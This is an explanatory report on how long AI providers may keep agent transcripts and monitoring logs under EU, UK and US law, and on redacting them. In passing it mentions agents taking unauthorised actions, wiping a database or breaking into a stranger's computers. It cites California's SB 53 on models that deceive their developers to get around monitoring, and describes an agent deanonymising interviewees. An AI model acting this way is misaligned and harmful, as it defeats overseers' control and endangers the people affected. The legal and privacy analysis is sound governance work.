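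According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation*, the court ruled that a company may copy customer data to test its systems and correct errors if this is compatible with the reason it collected the data. But it may not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections require. Digi could lawfully hold the same data in its main customer database, but it could not keep the test copy, because that copy had a separate purpose, which had ended.

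An AI provider may keep monitoring records only as long as its own purposes require. An employer may keep an employee's original email for years as business correspondence, but this doesn't entitle the provider to keep its copy for as long. Faster detection also shortens the period a provider can justify. If it finishes checking every transcript within 3 days, it needs another purpose, such as linking sessions from the same account, to keep them for the other 27 days of a 30-day period.

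Retrospective reviews are hard to fit under this rule. The CJEU also requires controllers to identify their purposes by the time they collect the data, but these reviews are meant to find things nobody was looking for then. A provider could define the purpose as finding unauthorised actions by its agents, including kinds it doesn't yet know about. That seems specific enough to justify keeping traces for a limited period, especially if the provider has scheduled the searches. The chance that something might turn up is probably not a purpose in the legal sense, because it would justify keeping traces permanently.

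The CJEU's *UF, AB v Land Hessen* (2023) adds the effect on the person to this assessment. Two people in Germany had been discharged from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted records of such discharges after six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA kept its copy for three years, as the German lawyer Thomas Helbing recounts in a commentary on the ruling. The court held that private agencies may not keep the information longer than the register does, so SCHUFA has to delete the entry after six months. A discharge is supposed to let people re-enter economic life, and a negative entry at SCHUFA makes that harder.

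The court also doubted whether an agency needs a parallel database during the first six months, while the public register is still available, but left that decision to the German court (Taylor Wessing, 2023). SCHUFA had followed an industry code of conduct with a three-year period, but the court held that such a code can't make storage lawful if it fails the balancing test. By the same reasoning, an AI provider can't justify keeping traces for 30 days or 2 years merely by showing that its competitors do the same.

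SCHUFA is less helpful on exactly how long traces may be kept. The six months in that case came from German lawmakers' decision about how long an insolvency should remain public, so they aren't a general allowance for keeping personal data. No legislature has set a similar period for suspicious conversations with a chatbot.

The closest guide to a specific retention period is a 2021 recommendation from the French regulator, the CNIL. It advises organisations to keep security logs for between six months and a year, and accepts up to three years in some cases where the organisation can show a need. But those logs record who opened, changed or deleted data, and when, so they resemble the metadata of an agent's session much more than its full text.

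No CJEU ruling applies these principles to AI transcripts. The table gives the most likely results, leaving aside the separate problem of health data.

| Record | 30 days | 6 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, never flagged | Defensible if monitoring uses the whole period | Hard to justify for all customers | Very hard to justify |
| Full transcript, flagged and awaiting review | Defensible | Only if a review really takes that long | Very hard to justify |
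| Full transcript, flagged and then cleared | For the rest of the ordinary period | No purpose left | No purpose left |
| Confirmed serious misuse | Defensible | Defensible | Defensible for the relevant parts while enforcement or legal claims continue |
| Metadata without the text | Defensible | Within the CNIL's usual range | Needs a specific reason |

This only works if the provider reviews flags promptly. In the invented example of a classifier that wrongly flags 1,000 sessions a day, a provider that cleared each one within two weeks would hold about 14,000 of them awaiting review, not 730,000. It would return the cleared sessions to the ordinary 30-day schedule.

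A provider investigating a break-in may need to keep the transcript beyond its normal retention period, and may copy it into a separate file to do so. *Digi* suggests that this is acceptable if the investigation is compatible with the original monitoring, and that the provider must delete the copy when the investigation and any legal claims end.

### Keeping records for research

The GDPR lets a controller store personal data for longer if it processes the data solely for scientific research, archiving or statistics and protects the people concerned, for example by pseudonymising the data. Research by private companies can qualify. A provider might therefore be able to keep a small sample of transcripts for a year to find out what its 30-day monitoring misses.

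The word "solely" makes this difficult. If researchers found a customer planning an attack in the sample, the provider would want to ban the account, but a record it uses for enforcement is no longer solely for research. The provider could separate the two uses by giving researchers a pseudonymised sample and setting out in advance the few emergencies in which they may report someone. Calling an ordinary monitoring archive research would be much harder to defend. The colleague's diagnosis would still need an Article 9 exception, and the research exception depends on EU or national law.

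### What the colleague can do

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets someone's data from another source must inform that person within a reasonable period, at most a month. The provider got the colleague's data from an agent working in her manager's inbox. To inform her, it would have to search the transcripts for people, identify them and find their addresses, which would intrude on them more than leaving the records alone.

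The GDPR exempts controllers from informing people when doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A provider with millions of transcripts can probably rely on this exemption, but it then has to protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information. A page on its website would satisfy the rule but would be little use to someone who doesn't know that an AI system read her email. The employer can't rely on the exemption for its own staff, because it knows who they are and can tell them that agents read their mail, which provider receives it and how long the provider keeps it.

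Someone who finds out that a provider is keeping her data can object, because the monitoring relies on legitimate interests. The provider must then stop using the data unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If neither exception applies, or if the storage was unlawful from the start, she can have the data erased. A provider investigating a real attack might be able to show compelling grounds, but it would find this difficult for a session that a reviewer has already cleared.

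The right is of little use when records are kept only briefly. A controller normally has a month to answer a request, and by then a 30-day record will be gone or nearly gone. The right matters much more when records are kept for 2 years, but the provider still has to find her in the transcript, even where the text doesn't name her. She would also have to know whom to ask. Her employer is the obvious place to start, since it can tell her which provider it uses and can instruct that provider to delete whatever it holds as a processor.

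### When text without names is still personal data

If a provider replaces the names in a transcript with codes it can reverse, the GDPR still applies to the transcript in the provider's hands, though it may not in someone else's. The CJEU dealt with this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key.

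The court held that pseudonymised data is personal data for a holder only if that holder has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. The SRB's duty to tell people which recipients would get their data also depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so the duty applied even though Deloitte saw only codes.

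If a provider masks the names in a transcript before a reviewer opens it, the text is still personal data for the provider, and all the retention rules apply. For an outside evaluator without the key, as for Deloitte, the text might not be personal data, but only if it doesn't identify anyone by itself. A message saying that the writer starts chemotherapy this week and will miss a particular project's Thursday meeting could identify her to anyone who knows the company. Her employer should name the AI provider as a recipient even if it masks her name before sending anything.

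### A safety scanner in the EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published a notice about its own use of GPT@EC, a chatbot service run by the European Commission. The service offers models on the Commission's own servers and in the Microsoft and Amazon clouds.

An AI Safety Scanner on the Commission's premises checks every prompt and response for abusive or harmful content. It works in real time and stores nothing for this purpose. The cloud companies' own abuse monitoring is switched off, and their contracts restrict them from viewing prompts or responses, so the companies keep neither.

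The text does survive in audit logs, which record each user's identity, email address and IP address along with the model, the prompt, the response and the scanner's result. The Commission keeps these logs for 1 year. It encrypts the chat details, and according to the EDPS nobody can read them in unencrypted form, not even system administrators. The notice doesn't explain how an auditor would then use them. The encryption is a strong form of access control if someone can decrypt the details for an investigation, but otherwise it is hard to see what purpose storing them for a year serves.

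The notice also sets periods of 6 months for login data and 2 years for billing data and user feedback. Users decide how long to keep their chat history, but the system deletes it if they don't log in for more than 6 months. Storage limitation requires a period for each purpose, and the notice sets these periods but gives no reasons for their length.

The notice also supports the idea that one organisation can be both a processor and a controller. The EDPS is the controller for its employees' use of the chatbot. The Commission's IT department is a processor when it provides the chatbot to them, and a separate controller for activities whose purposes it sets itself, including security logging and safety monitoring.

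A private provider couldn't copy the whole arrangement, because EU institutions fall under a separate law similar to the GDPR, and the EDPS relies mainly on its public task as the legal basis. The notice is also written for EDPS employees. Documents they attach may contain names and email addresses, and they are expected to check that they may lawfully enter such data. People named in the documents have to look in the EDPS's other published records to learn how a particular unit uses their information.

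### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The original version would have narrowed the definition of personal data. A new Article 88c would also have let companies rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. A compromise text of May 2026 dropped both proposals, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

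The AI provision has since returned. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the present definition of personal data but includes the provision as Article 88bis, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). None of this is law yet, and negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

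Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that Article 88bis covers the operation of AI systems as well as their development. Checking a running agent for misbehaviour could plausibly count as operation, which would remove most doubts about relying on legitimate interests. Cornelißen expects the balancing test to remain, because it is part of that legal basis. The right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, so the colleague could object even where the provider relied on a legal obligation.

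The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads the text much more pessimistically. It argues that companies' interests would generally prevail, even over people who have never been their customers, and that the safeguards only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the law better, because a reference to legitimate interests also makes the balancing test apply. But a regulator might well find it harder to rule against a company once the law has named AI as a legitimate interest, and this would affect people like the colleague most.

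The Council's exception for special categories covers only sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally, and a company that finds such data has to delete it. If deletion isn't technically possible, the company must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The colleague's diagnosis ended up in the monitoring log incidentally, but a monitoring log isn't training data, so the exception may not cover it. If it did, a reviewer who came across her message would have to delete it.

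Article 25a would write part of the *EDPS v SRB* ruling into the GDPR. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify the person, but would become personal data if that party passed it to someone who can. Processors would always be covered by the GDPR, so a provider working for a customer couldn't escape its duties by masking names.

Another change would affect when companies must report stolen transcripts. They must currently report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Council would require a report only when a high risk is likely, and would allow 96 hours. The theft of an archive of mailbox transcripts should still meet that threshold, given what people write in emails, but the company would make the first assessment. None of the changes that Cornelißen describes would set a retention period.

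Regulators' recent guidance doesn't set a retention period for agent transcripts either. The CNIL's June 2025 guidance on legitimate interests is about developing AI systems. In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned about unclear responsibilities along the supply chain, access to more data than a task needs, and agents that infer sensitive facts. These warnings describe the inbox problem quite well, but they leave companies to choose the retention period.

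### The United Kingdom and California

British law still largely follows the GDPR, including storage limitation, but it makes some monitoring easier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of *recognised legitimate interests*, for which a company doesn't have to do the balancing test. The list includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime. A provider could use this to look for fraud or hacking, if the processing is necessary. It would fit less well for an agent that wipes a database by mistake, which is misbehaviour but not usually a crime. British law also has a condition for using health data to prevent or detect unlawful acts, but the company must show a substantial public interest.

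California doesn't require a legal basis. Under its privacy law, larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data must tell people how long they intend to keep each category of personal information, or how they decide. They may not keep it for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. This resembles storage limitation, but the individual's rights are weaker. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person who asks, so it doesn't cover the colleague's diagnosis, which the provider collected from her manager's inbox. Even when the right applies, a business can refuse to delete information it reasonably needs for security.

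## Laws and court orders that require records to be kept

Data protection law mainly limits how long a company may keep records, but other laws and the courts can require it to keep them. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep event logs from some systems for at least six months. For four and a half months in 2025, a court order in a copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, even though those users were not parties to the lawsuit.

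### Event logs under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as AI for sorting job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. An agent that clears a manager's inbox isn't normally high-risk, but it would probably become high-risk if the manager told it to use the emails to work out who deserves a promotion.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people notice new risks or major changes to the system, and supervise it in use. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Developers of other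 high-risk systems have to decide for themselves which events to record.

Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep these logs, as far as it controls them. Article 26 puts the same duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, as the appliedAI Institute's guide for deployers explains.

"Provider" here means whoever develops the high-risk system and markets it under their own name, which is often not the company that runs the model. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on Claude, the firm is the provider of that tool and Anthropic only supplies the model. Anthropic can still delete the API traffic within 30 days, but the firm and its clients need their own logs, even if they have a zero data retention contract with Anthropic. Under Article 25, an employer that uses a general-purpose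 agent for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

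Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, while the minimum for logs is six months, as the software company Flux Point Studios points out. The documentation describes how the developer designed and tested the system. It should contain little about the people the system later deals with, so keeping it for ten years affects privacy much less than keeping transcripts that long would.

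### Whether a reasoning trace counts as a log

The AI Act doesn't mention reasoning traces. Article 12 requires a record of events, and the most natural reading of "event" is something the system did or that happened to it, such as a tool call, an error or a person overruling a recommendation. On that reading, a company could probably comply with a log that contains no reasoning.

A reasonable counterargument is that the six-month minimum also applies to reasoning traces if a developer writes them into its logs to help people notice risks. The logs must serve that purpose, and some misbehaviour is visible only in the reasoning. Once logged, the traces are part of what the system automatically records. No court has had to decide this, since the duties haven't started.

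Developers can avoid most of the problem by storing events and text separately. The event log could record that the agent opened message 4,512 at 10:03 and then moved a meeting. The message and the agent's reasoning about it could go into another store with a shorter retention period.

### An erasure request during the six months

Suppose that in January 2028 the employer in Dublin uses an agent to help decide whom to promote. The agent reads the manager's mailbox and ranks the colleague fourth out of five. The log contains each step and the full text of her message about chemotherapy. In March she finds out and asks her employer to erase everything about her in the log, but the six-month minimum runs until July.

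The employer can refuse to erase the events. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that a controller needs to meet a legal obligation under EU law, and Article 26 of the AI Act will by then be such an obligation. The employer therefore keeps the entries showing when the agent ran, which messages it opened and how it ranked her until July. They may also help her, because Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them.

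The log can identify her message without containing its text, so the employer doesn't need the text to comply and should erase it. The AI Act leads to the same result, since Articles 19 and 26 both allow exceptions to the six-month minimum under other laws, particularly data protection law.

The answer is less clear if the developer had a good reason to put the text in the log. The AI Act then defers to the GDPR, but the GDPR makes an exception for legal duties like the one in the AI Act, so the rules are circular. The GDPR should probably prevail because the AI Act leaves existing data protection rights intact. Someone must still decide whether the text is necessary, though, and neither law gives a test for that. Keeping her diagnosis also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, and a general duty to keep logs isn't obviously one.

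Erasure could also hurt her. If the agent ranked her lower because she was ill, her message and the agent's reasoning about it may be the best evidence of discrimination. She can instead ask the employer to *restrict* the data, storing it for her legal claim without otherwise using it. Irish law normally gives her six months to bring a discrimination claim, or up to twelve if she has reasonable cause for the delay. An employer that deleted its logs as soon as the AI Act allowed could therefore destroy the evidence while she still had time to sue.

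The employer's logging duty doesn't cover the copy the AI company keeps for its own monitoring. If she asked that company to erase her message, it couldn't cite the employer's duty as a reason to refuse.

### Incident reports and safety documents

Developers of the most capable models have other duties, mostly about safety plans and incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits these developers to monitoring their models after release and reporting serious incidents within 2 to 15 days of learning of them, depending on the harm (5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach). They must also gather what they can about the cause, including the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them, and keep their documentation of the incident for at least five years.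 In practice, they would have to save the relevant parts of the transcript. The code sets no retention period for transcripts that don't involve an incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. But the law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Such deception is close to scheming, and a developer would struggle to recognise it from a list of events alone.

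California's SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep transcripts. However, the state can fine a large developer for not following its own published safety framework. If the developer promised in that framework to keep agent transcripts for six months, the state could enforce the promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to keep details of their safety tests for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. That requirement did not cover customers' conversations, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

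The reporting deadlines all start when the developer learns of an incident, and none of these laws sets how far back it must be able to look. A developer that deleted every transcript after a day would find fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. The monitoring commitments in the EU code partly discourage this, since a developer can't monitor records it has deleted. Together, the rules imply keeping the transcripts of known incidents, and keeping recent ones long enough to check them. They are hard to read as requiring developers to store everyone's transcripts for months.

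OpenAI notes that it must report apparent child sexual abuse material. Since 2024, US law has required companies that make such a report to preserve the report's contents for a year.

A White House memorandum on computer security, M-21-31, offers a useful comparison. Issued in August 2021, it told US federal agencies to keep most security logs for 12 months in storage that analysts can search quickly, then for another 18 months in an archive. It told them to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours. Those copies can include the text of messages, as agent transcripts do, whereas most of the other logs show who connected to what and when. The most revealing records therefore have the shortest retention period, though this probably has more to do with the enormous size of the copies than with privacy.

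| Rule | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Event logs of high-risk systems | 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years from market launch |
| EU code of practice | Documentation of serious incidents | 5 years |
| California's SB 53 | Full versions of redacted safety documents | 5 years |
| US child protection law | Contents of reports of child sexual abuse material | 1 year |
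| US memorandum M-21-31 | Most federal security logs | 12 months searchable, then 18 months archived |
| US memorandum M-21-31 | Full copies of network traffic | 72 hours |

### The order to keep deleted chats

A *legal hold* is a duty, usually due to a lawsuit, to keep records that a company would otherwise delete. In US federal courts, the duty can arise without a court order, as soon as the company should expect the records to matter in litigation.

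The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to show that it reproduced their work, and in January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order this, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that many privacy laws also provide for deletion, and by May it still hadn't said whether it would preserve these chats without an order.

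Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, directed OpenAI to preserve and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later, Wang denied OpenAI's first request to reconsider.

The order covered most individual ChatGPT users, small businesses on the Team plan, and API customers without zero data retention. Writing for OpenAI in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025) objected that the order broke the company's privacy commitments and rested on speculation that the chats might help the publishers. In its formal objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and argued that no evidence justified it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order at a hearing on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI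 and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

The longer storage took away users' control over when their chats were deleted, and it did not help safety monitoring. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides had agreed to. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving new chats from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

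If an American deleted a chat in May 2025, OpenAI could therefore still have it long after the promised 30 days. The exception for Europe removed a conflict with the GDPR, but it came more than four months after the order, and OpenAI stored Europeans' deleted chats in the meantime.

### The demand for 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read some of the chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts their original demand at 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a start. OpenAI would remove identifying details first. It later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work.

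Wang rejected that offer and in November 2025 ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, she found that even chats containing no copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying counts as *fair use*, which US copyright law permits. OpenAI (2025) appealed, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he held that Wang had properly balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. He relied on the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details and an existing order restricting who could see the evidence.

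Stein also reasoned that users had less of a privacy interest than people whose phone calls are secretly recorded, because users gave their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. That is fair enough for users, but it doesn't apply to the people they write about. If a friend of the colleague with cancer had asked ChatGPT how to support her, her illness could be in the sample even though she never gave OpenAI anything.

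OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The publishers complained that this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that the logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. According to the publishers' July filing, OpenAI had assembled the larger set by June 2023 for internal evaluations, with identifying details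 removed. If so, a copy made for testing was still available almost three years later, whether or not the original chats still existed.

### The dispute over missing records

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. In their filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. By their account, it lost more than a million of the 20 million chats chosen for the sample and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all.

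OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The motion was still pending in September, so the publishers' claims remain allegations.

According to the filing, OpenAI keeps chats in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. In 2025 an OpenAI witness told the court that searching the compressed chats would require a new and expensive system. The publishers say that his later testimony contradicted this. If his first account is even partly true, some of the older records that a provider still has may be of little use for a retrospective safety review.

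OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample of 20 million chats, or one in about 833,000, and the publishers' own experts reported similarly low rates, according to PPC Land. The publishers argue that the replacements distorted the sample. Both sides asked the judge in September to decide the main copyright questions without a trial, and they were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

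### What a court can reach

A judge could override OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days, and the same is true of any company's stated period. OpenAI's terms had always made an exception for legal requirements, but few users probably expected a single requirement to cover nearly everyone at once. Anthropic's chats have ended up in court too. OpenAI complains that Judge Wang relied partly on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million conversations in another case.

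The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. Never keeping data therefore protects against a legal hold better than any deletion schedule, but only for content that the zero-retention arrangement covers. If Anthropic keeps a flagged session under its older zero-retention terms, a court can order it to continue keeping that session.

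Courts have occasionally gone further and required a company to save data that it wasn't storing. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to preserve details of users' requests that its server held only briefly in memory. The court stressed that its ruling was specific to the facts of the case. A provider's live scanner also holds prompts briefly in memory, so a future litigant could try the same argument.

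*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says neither company has addressed whether someone suing it could get records that are stored with the customer instead. US courts can require a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and OpenAI has already told the court that business customers' ChatGPT Enterprise logs don't meet that standard. Even if that argument succeeds, the litigant could still demand the records from the customer.

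AI incidents will lead to legal holds as well. Once a provider learns that its agent has broken into a stranger's computers, it should expect a claim and stop deleting the relevant transcripts. If the loss of evidence harms the other side's case, a court can make up for it, for example by limiting what the provider may argue. If the provider destroyed the evidence on purpose, the court can tell the jury to assume that it was unfavourable. Routine deletion before anyone had reason to expect a claim doesn't normally lead to these penalties.

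The number of people such a hold affects will depend partly on how well the provider can search its records. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. The publishers now say that claim was false. Four months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep every chat it would otherwise have deleted. A provider that can pick out one agent's runs, or one customer's sessions, has a much better chance of persuading a judge to let it keep deleting everyone else's records on schedule.

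## Redacting records before anyone reads them

A provider that must keep a record can still limit how much personal data people see in it. *Redaction* means removing or masking personal data before someone reads or stores the text. Software now finds most names and email addresses, but it is much worse at removing details that identify someone only in combination, such as an illness and the date of a missed meeting. Redaction can also remove evidence that a monitor needs.

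### The steps of redaction

Suppose the colleague's message read: "I'll miss Thursday's Larch review because I start chemotherapy that morning. Aoife Brennan." Larch is a project at her company. A full redaction process has five steps:

1. Find. Software marks "Aoife Brennan" as a name and also marks the email address in the header.
2. Decide. A policy determines which marked items to hide. It might keep the names of public companies and hide those of private individuals.
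3. Replace. The software deletes the name, puts a general label such as PERSON in its place, or uses a stand-in such as PERSON_1 that stays the same throughout the record.
4. Check. A second program or a person looks for anything the first pass missed, and for masks that have made the text useless.
5. Restore. An investigator who needs the real name asks for it, and someone with the authority to approve the request unlocks that one entry.

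The last step works only if the provider keeps the original text, or a table that links PERSON_1 to Aoife Brennan. Replacing names with labels that can be traced back through such a table is called *pseudonymisation*, and the text remains personal data for whoever holds the table. Destroying both the table and the original would protect Brennan better if the records were stolen, but an investigator who found that the agent had forwarded her message to a stranger could no longer work out whom to warn.

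### Rules, taggers and language models

Pattern rules match text with a fixed format, such as an email address or a 16-digit card number. They need little computing power and are easy to check. But they can't detect names such as "Aoife Brennan", and a rule for long numbers will also mask harmless order numbers. OpenAI describes such rules as good for narrow cases but poor at detecting subtler personal information.

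A trained tagger learns from labelled examples to sort words into categories such as names and addresses. It uses the surrounding words, so it can distinguish the name Rose from the flower. Researchers who publish text datasets often use Presidio, Microsoft's free redaction tool, which includes such a tagger. Taggers are fast, but they find only the categories they were trained on.

A language model can follow an instruction to look for anything that might identify someone. A tagger would find no name in the inbox agent's phrase "the sender", but a language model could recognise that it refers to a particular person and that her treatment is private. However, a language model costs more to run and may alter text it should have left alone. If it runs on another company's servers, the provider has to send the unredacted text there first.

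### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tagger that anyone can download and modify. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop and the text doesn't have to leave the machine. OpenAI uses a version of it in its own privacy work, but doesn't say in the announcement whether this includes abuse monitoring.

OpenAI (2026) built its redaction model from a language model similar to its open gpt-oss models. The company replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that labels every token in the text at once, and let the model use the words on both sides of each token. The model labels eight categories of sensitive information: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web or IP addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and access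 keys. Each category has four labels, for the beginning, middle and end of an item and for single-token items. One more label, for ordinary text, brings the total to 33.

A second procedure then picks the most likely consistent sequence of labels. For example, it excludes sequences that mark the end of a name without marking its beginning. Users can adjust it to mask more text and miss less, or the reverse. The surrounding software then deletes each item, replaces it, or sends the record to a person.

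OpenAI measured precision, the share of masked text that really was personal data, and recall, the share of the personal data that the tool masked. The results vary a great deal with the type of text:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual benchmark, with labelling errors corrected | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Passwords and keys in source code, corrected | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Medical and legal questions, without extra training | 41.4% | 79.5% |
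| Short English examples with a clue before the item ("my number is …") | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| The same with the clue after the item | 86.9% | 70.5% |
| The same with no clue | 81.6% | 58.4% |
| Items with unusual spacing | 69.9% | 63.1% |

The low precision on medical and legal questions is partly misleading. That dataset counts only the questioner's details as personal data, so masking someone else's name was scored as an error, although a provider that wants to protect third parties would want that name masked. Recall fell mainly because the tool missed unusual account numbers. Training the tool on a tenth of the dataset raised both precision and recall to about 96%, which suggests that a provider should adapt it to its own transcripts before relying on it.

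When the surrounding text gave no clue, the redaction tool caught only 36% of secrets and 21% of addresses. This matters for agent logs because a tool call may return a bare column of values. Recall also fell when the text explained early that a code word stood for an account number but gave the number much later. OpenAI thinks the training data contained too few such cases. The model's design probably contributes too. Each of its eight layers covers 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel at most about 1,000 tokens, and an agent transcript can be hundreds of times longer.

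OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool. It may miss initials, uncommon names and names that follow regional customs, so people whose names were rare in the training data may get less protection. For medical, legal and personnel records, OpenAI recommends that people be able to review the results.

In Aoife's message, the tool would probably mask her name and email address, and it might mask "Thursday" as a private date. Even if it worked perfectly, it would leave "chemotherapy", the most sensitive word in the message, and "Larch", because no category covers health or workplace projects.

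### Why high recall still leaves names behind

A tool that catches 97% of identifiers will still leave something in most long records. If a record contains *n* identifiers and the tool catches each one independently with probability *p*, it catches all of them with probability *pⁿ*. For 50 identifiers, the results are:

| Chance of catching each identifier | Chance of catching all 50 | Average number missed |
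|---|---|---|
| 97% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 99% | About 60% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

If a million records each contained 50 identifiers, a redaction tool with 99% recall would leave at least one identifier in roughly 400,000 of them. Fifty identifiers isn't many for an agent transcript, since the public coding sessions that Richards and colleagues collected averaged almost 50 tool calls, and a single call that opens an inbox can return dozens of names.

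In practice, misses aren't independent. If a tagger fails to recognise an Irish first name once, it will probably fail again later in the same record, so misses will tend to be concentrated in fewer records. A provider can reduce repeated misses by searching the whole record for any name the tagger finds at least once, but this doesn't help with a name it never finds.

The harm from a missed name also depends on how the provider replaces the names it catches. If the software changes "Aoife Brennan" to PERSON_1 in 19 places but misses one signature, that signature may reveal who PERSON_1 is everywhere else. The same miss would reveal less if the software replaced every name with PERSON.

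### Identifying people after their names are gone

Masking every name still leaves context that can identify people, and AI agents have made that context much easier to exploit. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that an agent with web search, given a few ordinary prompts, could identify the speakers in 6 of 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned specific research projects. It did so largely by matching their descriptions to published papers.

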